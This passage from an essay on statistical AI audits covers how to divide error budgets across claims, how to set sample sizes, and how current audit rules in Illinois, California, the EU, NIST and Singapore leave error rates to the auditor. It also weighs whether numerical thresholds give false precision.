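If each claim gets its own certificate and the regulator wants at most a 1% chance of issuing any false one, the simplest method is to divide β equally among the five claims, giving each 0.2%. The chance of at least one false certificate is then at most 5 × 0.2% = 1%, even if the results are related. The lower bound for each claim rises from 1,593 queries to 2,197, only 38% more for a limit five times as strict.

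The shares don't have to be equal. If one claim needs expensive medical experts to grade the answers, the auditor could give it 0.6% and the other four 0.1% each. The expensive claim then needs at least 1,785 queries, and each of the others needs at least 2,457. deVadoss suggests that a regulator set one limit for a whole company and let the company divide it among its deployments. The company then can't get a new allowance by splitting one product into several, as long as the regulator knows which products are the company's.

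If the chatbot gets a single certificate and has to pass on all five claims, the auditor doesn't need to divide β among them. A model that violates any one claim passes that part at most 1% of the time, so it passes the whole audit at most 1% of the time. False rejects become the problem, because a model with a 0.1% violation rate on every claim would fail at least one part 36% of the time if the results were independent. To keep this below 10%, the auditor can limit false rejects to 2% per claim, which takes about 3,200 queries with up to seven violations allowed. The auditor can use the same 3,200 conversations for all five claims if they come from the same source, but has to grade each conversation five times.

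### What current rules require

Lawmakers have started to require audits, but the legal texts leave most of these choices to the auditor.

The clearest example is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the comparable California and New York laws by requiring annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, the audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. The audit clause sets no error rate, sample size or confidence level.

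In this audit, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework, not whether the model's violation rate is below some limit. Sampling can still help. If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen safety decisions and all followed the framework, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such decisions broke it. The Act requires the report to describe the audit's methodology, so an auditor could state the error limits there.

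From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law to join a public registry (CalMatters, 2026). Registered auditors must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. Each audit report must describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence. The law sets no error rate, sample size or confidence level either, but α and β would be a natural basis for a claim about accuracy, and an unresolved verdict belongs among the limitations. A policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects further audit rules to follow.

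The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter often expects developers to use "at least the state of the art" when they assess and reduce serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that an appendix to the code applies the same standard to elicitation, the methods evaluators use to bring out a model's full abilities. An auditor can't calculate a number of queries from this standard because it covers only methods.

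The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their 2025 models. One entry mentions pass@5 results, which count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would score 41% on pass@5 if the attempts were independent. An auditor can therefore compare a system card's result with p0 and p1 only if the card specifies whether the rate is single-attempt or pass@5, and gives the number of tasks and the confidence level.

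NIST's guidance addresses the statistics more directly. Its *New Report*, a notice about the publication AI 800-3, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may fail to measure uncertainty accurately. AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation, such as the difficulty of individual questions, and NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. An auditor can use these methods to estimate how uncertain a result is, but how much uncertainty a regulator should accept depends on how much harm each type of error would do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a second document, a draft of voluntary practices that was open for comment until March 2026.

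Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on running evaluations. The document explicitly excludes interpreting results from its scope, so an auditor could follow it carefully and still have no rule for turning the results into a verdict.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics can object that a limit of 0.5% looks exact when the harm it measures is vague. In the chatbot example, a narrow definition might count only direct instructions to stop taking a medicine, while a broad one also counts remarks that a drug "may not be necessary". Suppose the auditor finds three violations in 2,318 conversations under the narrow definition and twelve under the broad one. The chatbot then passes only under the narrow definition, and a false-accept rate of 1% means little if the choice of definition decides the result.

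In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) raise a similar concern about their own system for grading auditors' independence. They warn that a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance", even if it gets a high grade. Their preprint describes a monitoring service that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of the data, even though nobody had tampered with the records. They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from and what the auditor left out. They also want the report to give the false-alarm rate and the faults the audit could detect, if someone has measured the auditor's performance.

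Leaving out numerical thresholds doesn't make an audit less arbitrary. An auditor who runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench and passes any model with no violations has still set a threshold. If violations occur independently across prompts, that audit accepts 7.4% of models with a violation rate of 0.5% and rejects 41% of models with a rate of 0.1%. The audit has these error rates even if the auditor never calculates them, and publishing them lets others debate whether they are acceptable.

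The auditor can also show how much the choice of definition matters. The two definitions above disagree on nine of 2,318 conversations, or 0.39%, almost the full width of the indifference zone. With that much disagreement, the auditor could accept the chatbot only if it passes under both definitions, reject it only if it fails under both, and otherwise report it as unresolved. False accepts then stay within 1% under either definition.

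I find this reply convincing for harms that people can recognise, even if they disagree about borderline cases. It's much weaker for harms such as gradual manipulation, where graders may not agree on what to count or may need to follow a user for months. A violation rate for single conversations could then be precise and still measure the wrong thing.
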